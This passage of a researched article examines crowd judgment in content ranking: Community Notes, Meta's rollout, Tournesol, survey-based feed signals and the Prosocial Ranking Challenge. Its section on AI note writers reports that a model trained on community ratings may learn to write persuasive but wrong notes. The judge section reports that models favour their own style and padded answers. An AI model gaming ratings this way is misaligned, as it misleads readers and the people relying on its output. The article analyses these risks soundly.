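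Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes with "helpful" status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The proportion of writers still active six months after their first note also fell, from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, so a strict threshold may gradually reduce the supply of notes. The top 10% of human contributors wrote about 58% of notes, and by May 2026 AI contributors were producing about half of the visible ones.

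### Accuracy and political balance

Published notes are mostly accurate, at least on the subjects researchers have checked. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites a 2024 *JAMA* study in which Matthew Allen and others examined 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable test because good sources are easy to find.

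Truong and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated 10,750 raters judging 20,000 notes of known helpfulness, then ran X's published algorithm on the ratings. When every rater judged every note in a small, unpolarised population, the algorithm made few mistakes. When ratings were as sparse as real ones, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every scenario. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, nearly 80% of the published notes were unhelpful.

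The first result matches what happens on X. The second is hard to reconcile with the vaccine study, but the simulation counts a note as "unhelpful" if its true helpfulness or neutrality falls short of X's threshold, so even an accurate note could count as unhelpful if it is slightly partisan.

Contributors write more notes on posts by Republicans than on posts by Democrats. *Request a Note* (2025) found the same pattern even among posts on which ordinary users had requested notes. Those requests were disproportionately about Democrats, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) points out. This pattern could mean that contributors lean left, that Republicans posted more misleading material, or both. Bridging makes it difficult for one side to publish notes without the other's support, but it doesn't influence which posts people choose to write about.

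Raters seem, if anything, slightly tougher on notes that cite left-leaning sources. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that citing a left-leaning source lowered a note's rated helpfulness by 3.8%, while citing an equally biased right-leaning source lowered it by 1.5%.

### Coordinated rating

A group that wants to influence notes can try to hide a good one or publish a bad one. Hiding a good one is easier, because it only takes enough disapproval to prevent agreement. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the person behind the account Shadow of Ezra asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours, and lost it after about a day. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another. The appeal's effect on the outcome is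 difficult to prove, since visible notes attract new ratings anyway.

In Truong and colleagues' simulations, X's algorithm stopped working when about 12% of raters consistently gave low ratings to notes they thought deserved publication. X removes raters who often disagree with the final results, but above that level the bad raters were numerous enough to change those results. An organised minority could therefore disrupt the system. Reaching 12% of all raters would take a huge campaign on a platform of X's size, but targeting a single note takes far fewer people.

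A bad note can be published only if opponents appear to agree on it. Selvam and colleagues showed that a group could fake this agreement, because the software infers a person's position entirely from past ratings. The group could build up accounts that look like political opponents and then have them all approve the same note. Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, at a cost of roughly $30, though none of the notes with the very lowest scores could have.

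They also found a flaw in the formula that, in rare cases, lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. If all the raters are on one side and someone at the far end of that side rejects the note, the best-fitting line tilts steeply upward towards the empty middle, so its height at zero rises.

These results come from simulations of the core formula without X's other defences, such as searching for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. As another defence, X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose whom X will ask, so if it asked 1% of contributors, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts. Four of the study's authors work on Community Notes at X, so they had an interest in showing that the problem was fixable, but they also published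 a weakness in their own product.

Tournesol limits the influence of a single account, while Community Notes mostly limits that of a single side. The two protections could be combined by giving verified people more weight in a bridging formula, which would make it harder to fake both sides of an argument.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes. Meta (2025) told the Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews its content policies, that it initially built the system on X's open algorithm. Notes can have up to 500 characters and must include a link. A post with a note keeps its full reach, whereas Meta used to reduce the distribution of posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

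Meta's Community Notes programme started slowly. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that only about 900 notes, about 6% of those written, appeared in the first six months. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* also gives the 6% figure. By September 2026, Meta counted over 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that more than 200 million Americans had seen one in July. It also claimed twice as many labelled posts per day as under its old US fact-checking programme.

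Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested whether the notes reach the same falsehoods as fact-checkers. Of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer. The volunteers may be correcting other posts that deserve it, but they are plainly not doing the work fact-checkers did.

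*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the more than 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of the same claim. Its most useful lesson is that Community Notes requires a separate note and ratings for each copy of a post, which is a serious disadvantage against people who post the same falsehood on hundreds of pages.

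In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The public can't see the notes yet. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) describes the test as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there. Earlier that year, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* had advised Meta to leave repressive countries out of the initial rollout until it could show that it protects contributors' identities. Mündges complains that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of the sixteen countries.

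TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors to Footnotes, its version of Community Notes, by July 2025, and Google has tested viewer-written notes on YouTube. Neither company has published enough data for outsiders to measure the notes' accuracy or their effect on the spread of videos.

### Agreement and truth

The main objection to bridging is that what opponents agree on may differ from what is true. Suppose a post falsely claims that an election was stolen, and a note cites the court rulings that rejected the claim. If nearly everyone on one side approves of the note and nearly everyone on the other rejects it, the formula treats the split as partisanship, and the false post stays up without a correction. Mündges says this gives partisans a veto. Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that the most important claims, especially polarising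 ones, may not get notes.

Defenders can reply that Community Notes only decides whether to show everybody a correction, so leaving a post without a note doesn't declare it true. A correction that half the audience rejects may achieve little. Published notes seem to reach both sides, since people of different parties found them about equally informative in Twitter's 2022 survey. Publishing notes by majority vote would correct more posts, but it would also let the larger side label the smaller side's opinions as misleading.

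This reply is convincing about the notes that appear but much less convincing about those that don't. Readers undecided about the election could learn from the court rulings even if committed partisans refused to. The rule is a reasonable safeguard against false corrections, but it can't be a platform's only response to false posts, especially when one side has a strong interest in believing them.

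Opponents can also agree on something false. The Oversight Board warns that X's design assumes a single main division in society, which may not be the one that leads to violence. Suppose the software learns a left–right axis in a country whose deepest conflict is ethnic. Left-wing and right-wing members of the majority group could then approve a misleading note about a minority, and the formula would count this as agreement between opponents. Adding more axes might help, but Selvam and colleagues caution that the software could then bridge differences in humour or writing style.

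Platforms could fill the gap by keeping professional fact-checkers alongside the volunteers. In comments to the Oversight Board, a European fact-checkers' network suggested publishing its members' notes automatically or giving their ratings more weight. Their notes could appear within hours and cover claims the public will never agree on. But many Republicans already consider fact-checkers biased, and letting fact-checkers publish notes automatically would remove the protection that made bridging attractive to them.

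## Can judgments on thousands of items rank billions?

Tournesol and Community Notes both need people to judge items one at a time, and there are far more items than willing judges. In September 2024, Tournesol reported over 10,000 active users. Its 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos therefore average at most 19 per user over more than three years.

The research firm Omdia estimates that YouTube had 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). Tournesol's volunteers had compared about 35,000 of them, or one in 830,000. University researchers put the total at nearly 15 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot, which would make the share one in 430,000. YouTube reports over 20 million uploads a day, which is another 35,000 videos every two and a half minutes.

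### How many videos need a score

Most YouTube videos don't need a public score. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) drew random samples of YouTube and found that about two thirds of videos had fewer than 150 views. Many uploaders seem to be making videos for friends or family.

Omdia estimates that 1% of videos account for 91% of viewing time, according to IBC. That 1% is still 290 million videos. Even if every video on Tournesol belonged to this group, volunteers would have compared about one in 8,000 of its videos. The compared videos could account for a much larger share of viewing time, because viewing may also be concentrated on a few videos within the top 1%.

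A site can recommend good videos from a catalogue of 35,000, much as a public library does. At ten minutes each, that many videos would last somebody who watches for an hour a day about 16 years. But the site can't rank the results of an arbitrary search, assess a video posted this morning, or identify which harmful videos YouTube should stop recommending. Tournesol has about 5.4 comparisons for every video. Volunteers would have to make over a million comparisons a day to match that for one in a hundred new uploads, but they have averaged about 150.

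Tournesol's browser extension doesn't seem to be gaining users. Firefox Stats' *Tournesol Extension* shows 2,647 Firefox users for the version released in September 2023. Tournesol's page in the Firefox add-on store listed 1,916 in October 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026. The drop since 2023 is harder to dismiss than the drop since October, which may not mean much because the number rose and fell between those months.

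The Chrome version has more users. Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* lists over 4,000 for the version of February 2026, and ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* lists 3,000 in early June, down 25% in a month. Both trackers show only whole thousands, so the true fall could be anywhere from a few people to many hundreds. The extension is also optional, and some users only read the recommendations, so these counts roughly indicate interest in the project but are a poor measure of how many people contribute.

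### Asking better questions

One way to get more out of few volunteers is active learning, in which the software chooses the questions whose answers should teach it most. Comparing a superb lecture with a dreadful one teaches it little, because the answer is predictable. In Tournesol's scoring model, the information that one comparison gives about the gap $t$ between two scores is

$$I(t)=\frac{1}{t^2}-\frac{1}{\sinh^2 t}$$

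A comparison gives the most information, one third, when the two videos are equally good. It gives about half as much at a gap of 2 points and about an eighth as much at a gap of 5.

Active learning can also concentrate on the best videos, as in the simulations that mixed ratings with comparisons. Fageot and colleagues chose each pair with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a+\theta_b}$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the scores estimated from the ratings. Two videos with estimated scores of 2 were therefore 55 times as likely to be chosen as two with scores of 0. Under this rule, though, a good video whose first rating is too low by chance may rarely be chosen for comparison.

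Active learning doesn't always help much. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared simply counting wins with an adaptive method that picks pairs by how uncertain their order is. With 8 to 256 comparisons, the two had almost the same error, measured against a reference built from 4,096 comparisons. The adaptive method was too conservative and left many pairs unresolved. But the test measured average error over all items, which is the wrong measure for a site that mainly needs to find the best ones.

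Tournesol is also limited because contributors can only judge videos they have watched. The software can suggest the best pair among those, or ask them to spend twenty minutes watching something new. Even if better questions made every answer ten times as useful, so that Tournesol could cover ten times as many videos, it would still cover only one YouTube video in 83,000. The basic model gives a score of zero to any video that nobody has compared, however good the questions about other videos are.

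### Predicting scores for unrated videos

Another approach is to predict the missing scores from data about each video, such as its channel, topic or transcript. The simplest version uses the comparisons to give each feature a weight, then scores every video by adding up the weights of its features.

This can break monotonicity, so that preferring a video lowers its score. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show the problem with a very small example. Suppose the only feature is the number of interviews with experts. Video A has one, B has two and C has none. A contributor prefers A to B. The model concludes that interviews make videos worse, and A has an interview too. With Tournesol's formula, and its usual prior on the weight, the scores are:

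| Video | Interviews | Score before | After preferring A by 5 | After preferring A by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1.63 | −7.07 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −3.27 | −14.14 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now ranks above B, as the contributor wanted, but has fallen below C, which the contributor never mentioned. The more strongly the contributor prefers A, the further A falls. In Tournesol's basic model, by contrast, even the strongest possible preference never lowers the preferred video's score.

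Fageot and colleagues argue that people who notice this might reasonably withdraw their judgments or start answering tactically. Their paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, asks which features are safe to use. To apply their test, first make a table $X$ of how much the videos' features overlap. The entry for two videos is the product of their feature values, added up over all features, so in the example it is 1 for A with itself, 2 for A with B, and 4 for B with itself. Then add a small number $\lambda$ to each entry on the diagonal and invert the table. If, for every positive $\lambda$, the result has no positive entries off the diagonal and every row adds up to more than zero, the model is monotonic, whatever comparisons people make. For A and B with $\lambda=0.1$, the inverse is

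$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 2\\ 2 & 4.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}8.04 & -3.92\\ -3.92 & 2.16\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row adds up to −1.76, so counting interviews fails the test.

The researchers explain the condition by analogy with heat. Each comparison pumps heat from the losing video to the winning one, and some of that heat then spreads to similar videos. If the features meet the condition, this spreading can never leave the winner colder than before the comparison.

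One version of the model uses channels to score unrated videos, by making each video's score the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. Suppose a contributor prefers a video from one channel to a video from another by 5, and both parts of the score have Tournesol's usual prior. The preferred video gets 0.88, and every unrated video on its channel gets 0.44. The other video gets −0.88, and every unrated video on its channel gets −0.44. In simulations with 20 items, knowing which group each item belonged to greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. But the researchers generated the true scores from the same kind of model, so the test was bound to favour it, and they did not try it on real videos.

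Richer features are harder to make safe. Combining two safe sets of features can produce an unsafe one. When the researchers generated random features for up to 15 items, the features were usually unsafe if there were many more items than features, as is normal on YouTube. A designer can restore the safety guarantee for a given set of comparisons by letting each video's own score vary enough, but the more it can vary, the less the model infers about videos nobody has compared.

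Channel scores alone would let Tournesol rank only a small fraction of YouTube. If its videos came from 5,000 channels with 500 videos each (both numbers are invented), channel scores would cover 2.5 million videos, or about 0.009% of YouTube. They would also reward a careless video on a respected channel and give an attacker a reason to buy such a channel.

To score the rest, a system would have to use their content, probably with a large neural network, and the guarantee does not cover such networks. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, observed the same problem in language models. After training on a judgment that one answer is better than another, a model may become less likely to produce the better answer. They prove, under mild assumptions, that common training methods keep a weaker property called local pairwise monotonicity. Roughly, a small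 update in favour of one answer raises it relative to the answer it beat. The example in the table above also has this property, since A fell less than B. How often a preferred item's own score would fall in a real recommender is still an open question.

### Letting language models write

Language models can also do some of the volunteers' work directly, and Community Notes has gone furthest with this. In July 2025, X began a pilot in which outside developers' AI systems write notes and only people rate them. These systems now write about half of the visible notes on Community Notes.

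In *Supernotes* (2025), Soham De and others tested whether a model could write notes that more people would accept. A language model combined the existing notes on a post into many candidate versions. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, then picked the version most likely to appeal to a varied group of raters. Participants preferred the new note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. This shows that models are good at writing notes people like, possibly because the notes are clearer and more neutral, or possibly just because they are smoother.

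*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by Haiwen Li and others, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, defends this division of labour. Models can check sources and draft notes for far more posts than volunteers can, while people still decide which notes appear. The paper also proposes training the models on the community's ratings. It acknowledges that a model rewarded for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, that human writers may lose interest, and that raters may face more notes than they can handle.

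A shortage of ratings could limit how much AI note writers help Community Notes. By January 2025, notes had about 69 ratings each on average. If AI doubled the number of notes and the number of ratings stayed the same, the average would fall to 34, below the roughly 40 that a note needs when only a tenth of its raters come from the smaller side. Many of the contested notes would then be left without a decision. X could direct raters towards the most promising notes, which would be a form of active learning.

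### Letting language models judge

If ratings are the bottleneck, the next step would be to have models supply them too, as researchers already do in experiments. The studies of hostile posts and of personal values on X, described earlier, used language models to label posts because people could not have read them all in time.

How well a language model's labels agree with people's depends on the question. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024), Chenyan Jia and others asked GPT-4 to score political posts for antidemocratic attitudes, and its ranking correlated at 0.75 with human labels. That is good enough to move the worst posts down a feed, but it leaves room for many mistakes about individual posts. Trained annotators can also agree on a fairly precise definition of antidemocratic attitudes, which they can't do for "should be largely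 recommended".

The best-known test of models as judges used answers by chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and others found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. However, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Two weaker models usually preferred an answer padded with repeated points, and GPT-4 sometimes did too. The researchers also saw signs that models favour their own writing, but had too little data to be sure.

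These models are very old, and current ones are far more capable. A designer can also fix the order problem easily by asking twice, with the order swapped. A model's preference for its own style is more worrying for a platform where AI writes much of the content, because the judge could steadily promote text and scripts that resemble its own.

### Whose judgment does a model reproduce?

High average agreement can hide poor agreement with particular groups. This matters especially for bridging, which depends on what each side thinks.

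Language models can imitate individuals fairly well when given enough information about them. Joon Sung Park and others (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which predicted their answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Training on survey data improves predictions of how groups will answer. Joseph Suh and others (2025) trained models on different groups' answers to thousands of opinion questions, and reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods.

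Simply telling a model to answer as a member of some group works less well. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine a group would say than to what its members said, and they varied less than people's answers.

That lack of variety could make a bridging system fail. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 55% of liberals would find a note helpful. A model that gives every simulated rater their group's most common answer would report 100% for both groups. A two-hour interview with each rater would help, but the rater could judge many notes in that time.

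### Extending human judgment or replacing it

People who favour using models argue that the realistic alternative is often no human judgment. Platforms already rank unrated posts by predicting clicks. A model trained on thousands of considered judgments would presumably serve readers better, even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a human moderator. It can also assess a post within seconds, before most people have seen it.

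Critics reply that this gives control back to whoever trains the model. A company that chooses the model, its instructions and the date of the next update can change millions of scores without changing any human judgments. Tournesol's cap on each person's influence would offer little protection, because the model alone would determine the scores of unrated videos. Its mistakes would also tend to skew scores in the same direction everywhere, whereas the mistakes of a thousand independent people partly cancel out.

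Human checks can answer some of this. A platform could ask people to judge a random sample of the items the model has scored, then correct the model's average by the average difference:

$$\text{corrected average}=\text{model's average on all items}+\text{average of (human − model) on the sample}$$

Statisticians call a general version of this method prediction-powered inference. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a sample of 400 videos measures the average bias to within about 0.2 points. The platform could measure the bias separately for health videos, or for videos that one political party likes. The method can detect a model that systematically favours one side, provided someone independent chooses the sample and publishes the result. It doesn't identify which individual videos the model got wrong.

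The checks work only if people answer for themselves. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33–46% of the workers they had hired online to summarise texts had used a language model to do it. The study was small, and those workers were paid by the task. Tournesol's volunteers have less reason to use one, but a tired volunteer could still ask a chatbot which of two long videos is better. Fewer volunteers may contribute if they see that a model scores everything anyway. The drop in active note writers on X shows how easily people leave, though it began before the AI pilot and so is not evidence of this effect.

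This danger seems manageable while models only write and predict, and people still make enough fresh judgments to test them. It becomes serious when a platform treats the model's output as human judgment and stops collecting judgments from people.

### Using the database to train language models

The founders also hoped that Tournesol's human judgments would influence language models. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a successful Tournesol could become the foundation of any safe and ethical large-scale algorithm, including conversational ones. Their main example was Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot with over 600 million users in China. They released Tournesol's public data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. They also asked people to use the data for the good of humanity, avoid applications such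 as targeted advertising, and preserve contributors' incentive to answer honestly.

No major AI company appears to have announced that it trained a chatbot on this data. Tournesol's researchers have applied their theory to language models, as Bareilles and colleagues did, but that is different from training a model on the volunteers' judgments.

Tournesol's database is probably large enough for AI developers to use. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, which many researchers have since used to train models, and Tournesol had more comparisons than that by 2024. The obstacle is that Tournesol's comparisons are of videos. A developer who wants a chatbot to give better medical advice needs to know which of two answers to the same question is better, and a preference for a lecture on vaccines over a documentary on housing doesn't help with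 that. Developers could train a model on the video transcripts to judge whether a text deserves a wide audience, though it would miss whatever the images contributed.

Public projects can also collect the more useful kind of comparison directly. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where people put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. The site had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026. Reading both answers takes a minute or two, and visitors get help with their own questions, a considerable advantage over asking volunteers to watch two videos for the public good.

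## Do feeds improve when they follow explicit judgments?

For years, YouTube has asked viewers to judge its videos and used their answers in ranking. In a 2021 post, YouTube explained that clicks were a poor guide, because someone looking for highlights of a tennis match might click on several videos of fans talking about it. In 2012 it added viewing time to the ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they don't value, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as "valued watchtime". In 2026 a YouTube help page still listed survey answers among the signals YouTube uses.

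These ratings are narrower than Tournesol's comparisons because they record only whether a video satisfied the viewer. YouTube concedes in its post that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube therefore also trains software on the judgments of human evaluators, who follow public guidelines on what makes a source authoritative.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

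*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where academics and staff from seven large platforms shared what they knew. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual posts.

A platform can only ask about a tiny fraction of what people see, so it trains a model to predict the missing answers. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for a video feed. Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. To use these answers in ranking, it dropped the neutral ones and trained a simple model to tell "likely" from "unlikely". The model's inputs are data that the platform has for every user and video, including its existing predictions of likes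 and other behaviour, so the model can estimate answers for people who have never seen the survey.

If $p$ is the estimated probability of a positive answer, the new ranking score is

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } p>0.76\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38\le p\le 0.76\\ -\beta\,(0.38-p) & \text{if } p<0.38\end{cases}$$

Meta chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With invented values of 0.05 and 0.5, a video with $p=0.8$ gains 0.05, one with $p=0.5$ is unchanged, and one with $p=0.1$ loses 0.14. The old score still mostly determines the ranking, so this feed ranks by engagement and uses the survey as a correction.

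The predictions are often weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a post with an above-average prediction has only a 56% chance of getting an above-average answer. But a feed chooses from many posts, and if it picked the 50 with the highest predictions out of 1,700, the actual answers for those 50 would average nearly half a standard deviation above the mean.

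In a 14-day live test, Bakhshi and colleagues' change reduced reports of bad content by about 1.4% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. The feed apparently got a little better at avoiding unwanted videos, but people kept coming back at almost the same rate.

Meta reports larger effects on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's previous rules labelled a video a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are the least surprising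 result, because the system was trained to predict survey answers. Violations of Facebook's content rules, which the survey did not ask about, fell by only 0.34%. Meta says retention improved but doesn't say by how much.

### Worth your time, or bad for the world?

Facebook has also asked people whether posts were worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook added predicted answers to the ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though the question didn't mention accuracy.

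In another survey, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, which is much closer to what Tournesol asks. An internal analysis found that the most widely seen posts, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to be rated bad and less likely to be rated good. The *New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had ranked those posts lower in the feed. Users saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version, which let users see more of these posts and did not reduce visits.

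Choosing the question gives a company a lot of control over the answer. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" sets a low bar, and that it is hard to get people to choose anything but the top two of five options. They also said platforms try different wordings to find one that agrees with quality measures they already have. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. A platform could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion, then tell the public that users had asked for it.

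### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Company tests seldom measure effects on society, and outsiders can't repeat them. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led an independent test. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, offering $60,000 in prizes and promising to test the winners on real users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three winning entries and two algorithms that the organisers chose themselves.

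Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top of their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. It sent the posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw the page. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same delay. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, but only 3,739 completed the final survey.

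| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
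| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, which is roughly how much it grows in two and a half years on the long-term American trend. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi's figure covers only feelings towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people feeling less warmly towards their own.

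The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The team named ten main outcomes in advance, and even if the algorithms had changed none of them, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one significant result, treating the outcomes as independent. Estimated polarization was lower with all five algorithms, which is encouraging, but they shared one control group, so an unusual control group could have pushed all five estimates in the same direction.

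Users' experiences got worse with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that included learning something useful and seeing something that affected them badly. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's plain-language summary, suggests that reading more news about the other side may be depressing, and notes that the team had little chance to test the algorithms on users first. Wellbeing and support for political violence did not change significantly. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more of it.

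The challenge also provides weaker evidence about explicit judgments than its aims suggest, because none of the algorithms ranked posts by what viewers said about them. The two bridging algorithms used classifiers that Google trained on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. Add News relied on two organisations' lists of reliable outlets. Diverse Approval sounds most like Community Notes, but it used a small language model to estimate how valuable the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post, and the team did not systematically check those estimates. Diverse Approval's failure to reduce polarization significantly is therefore poor evidence against bridging with real raters.

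These were also modest changes to people's lives. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. As in the earlier experiments, everyone else's feeds stayed the same. Members of the team are now building open recommendation software for Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. This software could show what happens when more people use such feeds.

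### What Tournesol does for its viewers

Tournesol's extension can put its recommendations on a user's YouTube home page. No published trial appears to have measured whether this changes what people watch, how much they learn, or how happy they are with how they spent their time. The research on Tournesol covers its scores and its defences, so the case that it benefits viewers still rests on the idea being plausible.

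Add News is probably the closest comparison to Tournesol, since it also inserted content that people had vetted for quality. It reduced polarization slightly, did not measurably increase users' knowledge of the news, and made their experience a little worse. Tournesol's videos are longer and cover much more than news, so its results could easily be better or worse.

Tournesol would struggle to run a decisive trial on the roughly 5,000 people who use its extension. If researchers turned the recommendations off for a random half, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 0.08 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.03, as in Stray's experiment, they would need about 35,000 people, or somewhat fewer if they also surveyed everyone beforehand. People who install the extension also already like the project. It would be better to recruit ordinary YouTube viewers, show half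 of them Tournesol's top videos for some months, and then test what everyone had learned and ask whether they were satisfied. Even a small trial could show whether people click on the recommendations at all.

### Buttons that people rarely press

A platform can let each user correct their own feed instead of asking everyone what deserves to be seen. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's controls do this. More than 20,000 volunteers installed an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. When someone pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one type of feedback, or none in the control group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and deleting a video from the viewing history prevented 29%, but "dislike" prevented only 12% and "not interested"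 11%.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found the same button much more effective. In the study, automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" on the home page removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic, on average. The two results are compatible because the automated accounts had no other interests and pressed the button repeatedly, while a person may press it once and go on watching similar videos. YouTube's controls seem to work for unusually persistent users, but 44% of the 300 Americans surveyed had never heard of the "not interested" button.

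Most platforms at Cunningham's workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any control beyond following accounts. Defaults matter much more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. A legal right to switch off a personalised feed will probably change little if users have to find the setting.

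The few people who press buttons such as "Show More" and "Show Less" can improve everyone's feed. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains how Facebook learned from these two buttons, which people press hundreds or thousands of times less often than they like or comment. Engineers first trained a model to predict common actions such as likes, then adjusted it using the rarer presses. The model could then estimate which button a person would choose for any post, even if that person had never pressed either. In another Facebook test, a model trained on people closing posts with the "X" button raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But people can also press such buttons to bury posts they oppose. Some platforms therefore limit the effect of these signals, and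 have considered giving users trust scores, as Tournesol does.

Newer tools let people say what they want in words. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in December 2025, which shows users the topics it has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some. Since early 2026, users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to say what they want more or less of, and their feed adjusts for three days. These requests are less ambiguous than pressing "Show Less" on a cousin's holiday photos, which could be about the cousin or about holidays. Meta does not appear to have published how many people use either tool or how much the tools change their feeds, and there seems to be no independent test on the scale of Mozilla's.

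They also let people ask only for what they want for themselves. People can write to the algorithm on impulse too, and a user who asks for more attacks on the other party will presumably get them.

### Do better feeds lose users?

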